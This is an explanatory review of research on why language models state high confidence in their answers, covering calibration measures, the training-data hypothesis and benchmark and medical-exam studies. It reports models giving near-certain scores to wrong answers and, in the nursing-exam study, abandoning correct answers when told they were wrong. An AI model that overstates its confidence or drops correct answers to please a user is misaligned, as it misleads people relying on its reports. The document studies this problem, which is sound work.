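# Why language models seldom report low confidence, and whether their training data is the cause

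## Stated confidence, calibration and the training-data hypothesis

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. When users ask how sure it is of an answer, it usually replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". Most papers call this verbalized confidence, here called stated confidence. If it tracked accuracy, users could check only the doubtful answers. In many published tests it tracks accuracy badly, because the scores cluster near the top of the scale for wrong answers as well as right ones. One explanation, the training-data hypothesis, is that the data a model learned from inclines it to give confident answers even where caution is warranted.

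Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, gave four models arithmetic word problems and told them to reply with only an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. In one problem, a driver with $350 fills a 150-litre tank that already holds 38 litres, at $3 a litre. The 112 litres he needs cost $336, so his change is $14. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 304 and put its confidence at 100%. The paper prints five of these problems with the replies, and GPT-3.5 got all five wrong with 100% confidence.

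A single wrong answer scored at 95% is weak evidence that the score was too high, because a well-calibrated model still gets 5% of such answers wrong. At 100%, a single error is enough to show that the score was too high. Testing whether scores are too high in general requires first defining what counts as the model's confidence, then examining a large set of answers.

### Number, phrase and token probability

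The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the number it states, but that number is itself generated text. After writing its answer, the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and it writes "95" because "95" is a likely continuation. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the number matches any other quantity in the computation.

A model can state its confidence by choosing a phrase from a fixed list. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered models seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Researchers can also look at the wording of the answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) contrasts an assertive "is" with a hedged "might", and counts "I don't know" as another expression of doubt. Any conversion from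 words to numbers adds error, because the words are vague. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Researchers can use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. On a multiple-choice question, they look at the probability the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text, or token. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability it assigns to the word "true". Both methods require access to the model's output probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

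Stated confidence and token probabilities can disagree because they measure different things. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the claim is false. A stated score refers to the claim as a whole, but it may still carry less information than token probabilities do. On 2,487 medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that every model typically stated 90% or more whether or not it was right. Token probabilities were also high, but they varied more and were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was correct. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token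 probability only partly explained the scores that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral reported.

A model's wording can also convey a different level of confidence from the number it states. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), GPT-4 rated how confident other models' answers sounded, and people checked the ratings. The tone was considerably worse calibrated than the stated scores. Apart from outright refusals, models rarely expressed uncertainty unless the prompt told them to.

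### The measures

There are $N$ answers. The confidence in answer $i$ is $c_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

$$P(o = 1 \mid c = p) = p,$$

so that of the answers it gives 45%, about 45 in 100 are right.

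Overconfidence is confidence in excess of accuracy on the same answers:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i > 0.$$

Here, "overconfidence" means a systematic tendency for confidence to exceed accuracy, as it does in *When Confidence Fails* (2026). Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, use the word slightly differently, for a high confidence score on an inaccurate prediction.

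Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Zero is best. Because of the absolute value, ECE cannot tell overconfidence from underconfidence, so Groot and Valdenegro-Toro add a signed version, the net calibration error, which drops the absolute value and is negative when a model is overconfident. (Their printed formulas divide by the number of bins instead of the number of answers. This looks like a misprint, since their results fit the standard definition.)

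The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2.$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

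A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 90% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0.30, its Brier score 0.33 and its AUROC 0.5. If it states 60% every time, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. The model is now perfectly calibrated on this set, but its stated confidence still doesn't help the user find the four wrong answers. A method that lowers all scores together can therefore correct overconfidence without making the scores better at identifying errors.

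### How training data gets into a model

Developers build a chat model in two stages, and the hypothesis can apply to either.

Pre-training produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters to give high probability to whatever comes next in a very large body of text. If a continuation follows a context 30% of the time in that text, the best prediction is 30%, and training pushes the model towards it. This also applies to statements of confidence. The model learns how often "100%" follows "I am", and the objective includes no separate check on whether the writer was right.

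Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers. They also have people compare alternative answers, train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Developers can also reward results that a program has checked, such as the answer to a sum. Human judgement enters through the examples and the comparisons. Beigi and colleagues note that annotators' judgements are inconsistent and biased, and that reward modelling may make these problems worse.

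### Who proposed the hypothesis

The suggestion that stated scores imitate human ones comes from Xiong and colleagues. They saw that scores fell mostly between 80% and 100% and in multiples of five, and remarked that models "might be imitating human expressions when verbalizing confidence". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) had described similar number patterns in a training corpus, and Xiong and colleagues based their suggestion on this resemblance, which can't show that the training data produced the scores. Zhou and colleagues had also raised the possibility that models mimic observed language use and do not truly reflect uncertainty, but their experiments measured how inserting phrases like "I'm certain it's" into prompts affected accuracy. Xiong and colleagues extended the idea to the scores models give themselves, and offered it as a possibility.

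*Overconfidence is Key*, by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, measures overconfidence but does not trace it to the training data. It comes closest when it cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2022), who found that pre-trained models' confidence kept rising during training whether or not their predictions were accurate.

Ulmer and colleagues argue much more firmly that biases in the training data cause the miscalibration. They look for such biases in pre-training text, example answers and preference data, but concede that they cannot be sure the tested models trained on the text they counted. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) addresses that problem with TracVC, a method for tracing a model's confidence expressions back to its training data.

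### Three versions and their predictions

"The training data did it" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

The number-frequency version is closest to what Xiong and colleagues had in mind. High and round percentages are common in text, so a model that has to produce a percentage produces one of those. On this account, the score mostly reflects which percentages are common in text and has little to do with the question.

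According to the assertion version of the hypothesis, models learn to sound sure because people write down what they believe and seldom record that they do not know something. An encyclopedia, for example, has articles on the things its editors could find out about, but no list of the questions they could not answer. Training text therefore contains many answers and few admissions of ignorance.

In the post-training version of the hypothesis, models learn to sound confident from the data used after pre-training. People who write example answers tend to leave out hedges, and people who compare answers tend to prefer the unhedged one. A model trained on these data will favour confident replies even if its pre-training text did not encourage them.

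The table sets out what each version predicts if it is the main cause.

| Version | Base models | A changed scale | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-frequency | The favourite numbers appear before any post-training | Scores follow the numerals common in text, so their relative height shifts with the scale | Examples with well-matched scores correct the numbers but do little for the wording |
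| Assertion | Stated confidence is already too high, in numbers and in words | Scores sit near the confident end of any scale, including one made of words | Examples that admit ignorance lower confidence in every format |
| Post-training | Stated confidence is much closer to accuracy | Scores sit near the confident end of any scale | New example answers or preference labels remove most of the fault, with the pre-training text left as it was |

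The scale test best distinguishes the versions of the training-data hypothesis when a model is asked how likely its answer is to be *wrong*. The number-frequency version predicts large numbers again, which would now express doubt, while the other versions predict small ones.

The base-model test requires the confidence scores that models *state*, because good token probabilities are compatible with all three versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that base models are generally well calibrated, but much of the earlier work behind that statement concerns token probabilities, so it supports the post-training version less than it seems to. Suppose 70% of writers flatly assert one answer to a question and 30% flatly assert another. A model that learns from them could give the first answer a token probability of 70%, which may be about right, and still phrase either answer with complete assurance.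 Stated scores are awkward to collect from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

Retraining is the weakest of the tests because it could correct overconfidence without showing what caused it. Training on confidence scores that match accuracy might work even if the model's overconfidence had nothing to do with numerals. A failure would tell us more, particularly if the scores stayed as high as before after training on new preference labels. Both versions of the hypothesis could also be true, with the number habit coming from pre-training and the preference for sounding sure coming from the raters.

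Two rival explanations do not depend on the content of the training data. One is grading that rewards guessing. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always has the higher expected score, and training towards such tests teaches a model to answer even when it is unsure. The other is a model's commitment to its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that models gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the identical answer presented as the user's. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that estimating confidence separately from answering reduced overconfidence.

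## Why seldom giving low scores leads to overconfidence on hard questions

A model that seldom gives low scores may be right most of the time. Seldom giving them is a fault only when the model's accuracy is low enough, and a short calculation shows how low that is.

### A lower bound on mean confidence

Suppose a share $s$ of a model's scores lies below some level $t$, and the rest are at $t$ or above. The mean is as low as it can be when every score in the first group is 0 and every score in the second is exactly $t$. So

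$$\bar{c} \ge (1-s)\,t.$$

If accuracy on the same answers is below $(1-s)t$, the model is overconfident, whatever the individual scores were.

A model that reports at least 80% confidence on 95% of its answers has a mean confidence of at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. If it gets 90% of an exam right, it may or may not be overconfident, because its mean confidence could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. On an exam where it gets only 40% right, it is overconfident by at least 36 points.

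Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. The mean score was therefore at least 78.7, so the models needed to answer nearly four in five questions correctly to avoid overconfidence. On a subset of 842 questions, they answered 28% correctly.

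If the cut-off for a low score is itself low, knowing that few scores fall below it gives only a weak lower bound on the mean. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models put fewer than 5% of their scores below 50% on a set of maths problems. This guarantees only that the mean was at least 47.5%, but it must have been well above that because the scores clustered at a few high values.

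The bound also applies to the hard questions alone. If they make up a share $h$ of the exam, at most $s/h$ of them get a low score, even if every low score goes to a hard question, so mean confidence on the hard questions is at least $(1 - s/h)\,t$. With 5% low scores and 30% hard questions, at most one hard question in six gets a score below 80%, and mean confidence on the hard questions is at least 66.7%. A model that gets 35% of them right is overconfident on them by more than 31 points, even if its average confidence over the whole exam is close to its accuracy.

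### One exam, three sets of scores

Suppose an exam has 100 questions, 70 easy and 30 hard. A model has a 95% chance of being right on each easy question and a 35% chance on each hard one. On average, it will get 66.5 + 10.5 = 77 questions right and 23 wrong, and 19.5 of the wrong answers will be on hard questions.

Now let three models give these same answers and differ only in their scores. The first always states 90%, the second always states 77%, and the third states 95% on easy questions and 35% on hard ones. The expected results are:

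| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Overconfidence on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.13 | 0.194 | 0.50 | 55 points |
| Always 77% | 0 | 0.177 | 0.50 | 42 points |
| 95% or 35% | 0 | 0.102 | 0.86 | 0 points |

The second model has an ECE of zero because its errors cancel out. It is 42 points overconfident on the hard questions and 18 points underconfident on the easy ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score is harder to game because only the true probabilities minimise it.

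The Brier score can tell the second model from the third because it contains two separate things. Let $\bar{o}$ be overall accuracy, and let $a_k$ be the accuracy of the $n_k$ answers that got the score $c_k$. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across scores, so it is zero for any model that always gives the same score. The last term depends only on accuracy and is 0.177 for all three models. The first model's reliability adds 0.017 to it, the second model adds nothing, and the third model's resolution subtracts 0.076.

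A model that gives only low scores can have the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues had their models choose a phrase such as "mostly guessing", converted the phrases to probabilities and recalibrated them. On the 842 questions, these scores had an ECE of 0.033, and in nine of the ten groups of questions they never rose above 50%. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question and used their agreement as a measure of confidence. Agreement had a worse ECE, 0.068, but twice the resolution and a better Brier score. The recalibrated scores had a lower ECE because they stayed near the overall accuracy.

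A model can also be badly overconfident and still rank its answers correctly. If it states 99% on the easy questions and 90% on the hard ones, it never gives a low score, but it ranks the answers exactly as the third model does. Someone who had graded a sample of its answers could learn to read its 90% as 35%.

### A rule for checking answers

Suppose a person checks every answer with a score below 70%. The first two models give no scores that low, so the person checks nothing and misses all 23 expected errors. The third model gives the 30 hard questions scores below 70%, so the person checks those answers and finds about 19.5 of the 23 errors. The other 10.5 answers checked are correct. Checking 30 answers at random would find about 7 errors.

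Neither moving the threshold nor lowering the scores helps the first two models. With a constant score, the checker sees either every answer or none, wherever the threshold is set. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a correction preserving the order of the scores can repair calibration but cannot improve the ranking.

Where the threshold should be depends on costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of a human review and tunes the threshold on held-out data. If the scores are well calibrated, the threshold follows directly: a check is worth its cost when

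$$c < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}.$$

A threshold of 70% is right when a check counts as a loss of 3 and a missed error as a loss of 10. Trusting every answer on the exam then gives a total loss of 230, and checking every answer gives 300. Using the third model's scores with this threshold to decide which answers to check reduces the total to 125, with 90 from the checks and 35 from the errors still missed.

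Alves and Vermeersch found this problem in a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. They collected 10,705 answers, nearly all to questions that could be answered from a passage provided with them. The model stated only eight distinct confidence scores. These scores had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest of the methods compared, but their resolution was 0.012, and their Brier score of 0.15 was barely better than the 0.16 that a constant score would give. A threshold of 50% accepted almost every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 80% of all answers.

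A small classifier that read the model's internal state did much better at the same threshold. The answers it accepted were 95% right, and they included 76% of all the right answers. Its ECE was 0.22, three times as bad. Anyone choosing by ECE would have picked the stated scores. (The comparison isn't quite even, because Alves and Vermeersch had trained the classifier on graded answers from the same datasets.)

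### Why empty bins make ECE hard to read

When nearly all scores lie between 90% and 100%, nine of the usual ten bins are almost empty, and expected calibration error (ECE) reduces to the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. ECE then depends more on how hard the test was than on the scores.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. On clean images, the model was 99% accurate and stated high confidence nearly every time, so its calibration looked good. In the worst low-light condition, accuracy collapsed but the stated scores barely moved, and their ECE rose to 0.650. Even on the clean images, a confidence measure taken from inside the model beat the stated scores at detecting errors by more than 0.4 in AUROC, although the two looked the same on a calibration plot.

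*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a crowded bin can also hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of its answers 91% confidence and is right on 99% of them, and gives the other half 99% confidence and is right on 91% of them. All the answers fall in the top bin, where confidence and accuracy both average 95%. ECE is therefore zero, even though the answers with the higher score are less likely to be right.

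Splitting a bin in two can only raise ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors that cancelled out in the original bin may no longer cancel. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed ECE for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins and 0.102 with 20, a rise of about a quarter with no change in the answers or the scores.

One remedy is to put equal numbers of answers in each bin. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends this because sparse bins make comparisons between models unreliable. On the GPT-5.2 data, Dai and Wang got 0.051 this way. But if two thirds of the answers have a score of exactly 100%, at least six of the ten bins will hold mostly or only that score, and which tied answers go in which bin will depend on how the software sorts them. For a model that gives only a few different scores, a list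 of each score with its accuracy is easier to interpret.

### Could high accuracy justify the high scores?

A model may seldom report confidence below 90% because its answers seldom warrant a lower score. A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether this is true, since uniformly high scores produce a low ECE on any easy test. Two kinds of data would show whether it is.

One measure is accuracy at each confidence score, which Dai and Wang report for the score each model gave most often. By this measure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident on both MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It stated 100% confidence on 66% of MMLU questions, and 83% of those answers were right. On TruthfulQA it stated 100% on 70% of questions, but only 75% of those answers were right.

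Some of Dai and Wang's figures must be wrong, though. They report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but given how many wrong answers had the maximum score, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.64 on any of their three datasets.

The other kind of data is confidence scores on questions whose difficulty is known in advance. It isn't enough to check a model's confidence on the questions it got wrong, because even perfectly calibrated scores look overconfident on that selection. The third model in the exam example is never overconfident on either group of questions, yet its mean confidence on its own errors is 44%, while its accuracy on them is zero because only wrong answers were selected.

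Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, told eleven models, released in 2024 and 2025, a person's sex and minimum age. Each model had to guess the age at death and state its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance for any guess, so the difficulty is measured independently of the models. On the one-year questions, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. On the twenty-year questions, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. So the models did give low scores when the task was plainly hard, but not low enough.

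Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. In the exam example, the two constant models have a slope of 1 and the third has a slope of 0. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a slope of 0.053. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

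A steep slope is not by itself evidence that a model has learned to sound sure. Michael and colleagues give a simpler explanation, also applied to people by psychologists, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes too little with difficulty. This makes a model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones even when its average confidence is right, as with the model that always states 77%. A learned habit of confident answers should also raise the average. On the life-table test, the chat models' average confidence was too high, at 66.5% against 52.8% accuracy, while the reasoning models stated 53.5% and scored 54.2%.

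## What benchmarks and exams show about the scores models give

The life-table test gave the true chance that each guess was right. Most benchmarks record only whether each answer was right, so researchers report how often a model states each confidence score and how often the answers with that score are right.

Xiong and colleagues did this for five models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions in subjects such as arithmetic, sport and law. They found scores in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, as have many later tests. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's higher accuracy would have lowered its ECE even with unchanged scores. Average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63, so GPT-4's scores were still a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

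The same thing happened within a single model when the prompt changed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 when it answered directly. When it was prompted to work step by step, its ECE fell to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4, working step by step, stated 100% confidence on every problem and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE of 0.064 was the same as its error rate.

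Xiong and colleagues also tried asking for several guesses with a probability for each. Across five sets of questions, this gave GPT-3.5 an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.25 and 0.56 for the step-by-step prompt. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed was even better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.93 on GSM8K. GPT-3.5's answers evidently varied more on the problems it got wrong, but its stated scores hardly reflected this.

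A cluster of scores at 95% doesn't show what caused it, because all three versions of the training-data hypothesis predict such a cluster, and training that rewards guessing would also produce one. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to change something and see whether the scores move. The confidence scale is one of the easiest things to change.

### Six models on the usual scale

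Dai and Wang first measured how models use the ordinary scale. They gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The prompt asked for a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The table shows averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Most common score | Share of answers with it | Share with the top three scores | Distinct scores used | Accuracy at the most common score | Accuracy overall |
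|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

The models had 101 possible scores and used between 15 and 28 of them. When giving its most common score, every model was less accurate than that score implied, by 10 (GPT-5.2) to 29 points (Qwen3-30B).

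The last two columns show a second problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it scored at 100 and 78% of all its answers, so it must have been right on about 76% of those it scored below 100. Someone who trusted only the answers scored at 100 would have improved accuracy by about one percentage point.

These figures need confirmation for several reasons besides the impossible AUROC mentioned earlier. For each of the six models, accuracy at the most common score falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Accuracies measured on separate sets of questions are very unlikely to differ by the same amount twelve times. Dai and Wang also give the entropy of Gemini's scores, a measure of how spread out they are, as 0.95 bits. But if 68.4% of its scores had one value and 92.1% had one of three, the entropy must be at least about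 1.37 bits. Finally, they report that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the GSM8K problems step by step, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that the much older GPT-4 solved 93.6%.

Other studies support the general picture in this paper. Alves and Vermeersch found only eight distinct scores in more than 10,000 answers from a small model, and the medical studies below also found that scores clustered on a few values. The experiments with changed scales have less independent support, so the exact numbers in the next few paragraphs should be treated with caution.

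### What happens on other scales

Dai and Wang then changed the ends of the scale, but the lowest permitted number always meant no confidence and the highest always meant absolute certainty. On each scale in the table, about one permitted number in five is a multiple of five, so a model that did not favor multiples of five would give one about a fifth of the time. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result among the six models.

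| Scale | Multiples of five available | Scores that were multiples of five | Replies well outside the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21 of 101 | 88.7–96.5% | 0–0.1% |
| 0–97 | 20 of 98 | 85.3–93.8% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0–73 | 15 of 74 | 71.2–82.6% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 3–38 | 7 of 36 | 58.3–68.4% | 8.6–21.2% |

The models favored round numbers less on the odd scales, but the preference remained strong. On the ordinary scale, Gemini gave 100, the score for absolute certainty, to 68.4% of its answers. On the 0–97 scale, where 97 meant absolute certainty, 93.8% of its scores were still multiples of five, so at most 6.2% could have been 97. Most of the answers that had scored 100 must therefore have received 95 or another round number instead. This is good evidence of a habit of using round numbers, because the prompt gave 95 no special meaning.

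On the 3–38 scale, up to a fifth of the replies fell outside the permitted range by more than 5% of its width. If most of those replies were 90s and 95s, they would be even stronger evidence of the habit, but Dai and Wang report only how many there were.

Models' habit of writing certain numbers explains why their scores are round, but an experiment that raised the lower end of the scale suggests that it explains less well why the scores are high. If a model that favours 90 keeps writing it out of habit on a scale from 60 to 100, its score is only three quarters of the way up the scale. The spread of its scores, in points, should also stay about the same. Dai and Wang instead found that the models' scores clustered more tightly near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about 3 on the 60–100 scale, and ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

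This is closer to what the assertion and post-training versions of the training-data hypothesis predict. The simplest explanation of both results is that models have one habit of giving scores near the top of the scale and another of choosing a round number there. The 60–100 scale can't separate the versions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B, because the score they gave most often was 100, which was still the top of the scale.

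Dai and Wang suggest that the clustering comes from how often numbers occur in pre-training text, though they did not count numbers in any training text. They base this on token probabilities from two of the models. On the ordinary scale, multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability that Llama 4 Maverick gave to its five most likely next tokens, and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. These shares correlated strongly with how often the models wrote multiples of five (0.93 and 0.91). A strong correlation is almost inevitable, because the models were set to write the most probable token each time. The result confirms that the models favoured round numbers but does not show where they learned to do so.

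Dai and Wang also reversed the confidence scale for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, so that 0 meant certain and 100 meant no confidence. They report that metacognitive efficiency, a ratio based on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. They don't give the scores themselves or say whether they converted them back to the usual scale before calculating this ratio. If they converted them, GPT-5.2 followed the new labels, and the result counts against the number-frequency version. If they didn't, GPT-5.2 ignored the labels and kept giving higher numbers to the answers more likely to be right.

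A shorter scale helped a little. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, metacognitive efficiency rose for all six models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B, which Dai and Wang added as a check. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini's from 0.15 to 0.11. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's scores that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3%. A 0–5 scale was too short, and every model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones least well on it. The scale therefore causes part of the problem with stated scores, but on these figures a better one leaves most of the overconfidence.

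### Professional exams

Exams for doctors and nurses are a stricter test of whether models' confidence scores change with difficulty, because models do much better on some of these exams than on others.

The main run of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, in May and June 2024, used questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 gave confidence scores above 98 to 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o did considerably better, getting 89% of the questions right with a calibration error under 10%. The answers it scored above 92 were right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest.

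GPT-4o's confidence scores stayed high on an exam where it was less accurate. *Performance of the Large Language Models* (Xu, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2025 test of GPT-4o and three other systems on 237 questions from China's 2024 nurse licensing exam. One of the systems, Sider Fusion, is a browser extension that passes each question to one of several models. Each system explained every option, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted 8 or more as high.

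| System | Right answers with a high score | Wrong answers with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 of 166 | 67 of 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 204 of 205 | 30 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 199 of 202 | 33 of 35 |
| Sider Fusion | 146 of 151 | 76 of 86 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 70%, nearly 20 points lower than on the US exam, yet it gave a high confidence score to 98% of its answers. The two studies used different scales and languages, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the scores tracked accuracy, they should have dropped visibly instead of staying near the top.

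The few low scores were useful warnings. Across the four systems, only 28 of 948 answers got a score below 8, and 18 of those 28 (64%) were wrong, compared with 24% of all answers. But those 18 were only a small share of the 224 errors.

Good confidence scores are high much more often for right answers than for wrong ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only system for which this difference was not statistically significant. They treat that as a possible sign of better calibration, which is backwards, because it means the study found no clear evidence that DeepSeek's scores differed between right and wrong answers at all.

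The researchers also told each system that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. GPT-4o changed 36% of its answers after the first challenge, and the other three changed between 32% and 34%. After three rounds, GPT-4o had replaced 41 right answers with wrong ones and corrected 18 errors. A person who was at least 80% sure would presumably not change their answer so often just because someone said it was wrong. Still, models may do so because they have learned to defer to users, so these reversals don't prove that the models were less confident than their earlier scores indicated.

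Scores of the same kind look different in a study where accuracy was higher. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports, each once with the patient's details and once without. The models were GPT-4o mini, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all superseded by the time the paper appeared. A fourth model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of a panel of specialists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

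Grok gave the maximum score of 10 to 69.2% of its answers. GPT-4o mini gave 9 to 84.0% of its answers, and Claude gave 9 to 70.9%. The paper's counts imply that 95.9% of Grok's 10s were correct, compared with 85.7% of GPT-4o mini's 9s and 94.5% of Claude's 9s. If a score of 9 means 90% confidence and 10 means 100%, Claude was slightly underconfident at these scores, and the other two were overconfident by only about 4 points.

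Shin and colleagues nevertheless report a "calibration deficit", and they emphasise that 88.4% of clinically serious errors had a score of 8 or more. (The breakdown by model gives 129 of 146 such errors, although the abstract puts the total at 131.) That percentage covers only errors, so it has the selection problem described earlier. Their stronger finding is that scores and answer quality had a correlation of at most 0.124, which means the scores did little to distinguish bad answers from good ones, even though their overall level was about right for these questions.

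Claude was a partial exception. It gave a score below 8 to only about 3% of its answers, but to 10 of its 26 serious errors. Its serious errors were therefore more likely than its other answers to get a low score, though the numbers are small and come from one model on one task.

### When the options have to share 100%

The clearest exception to the pattern of high scores is *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), which asked for the scores differently. It gave 12 models 655 exam questions in five medical specialties, plus two rewordings of each. The prompt asked for a confidence in each of the four options, adding up to 100%.

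GPT-4o got 73.8% of the questions right and averaged 63.0% confidence, so it was underconfident by almost 11 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were also underconfident, by 3 to 6 points, and Qwen2-72B's average confidence was almost equal to its accuracy. The other seven models were overconfident by 18 to 34 points. GPT-3.5, for example, got 49.0% of the questions right and averaged 82.3% confidence.

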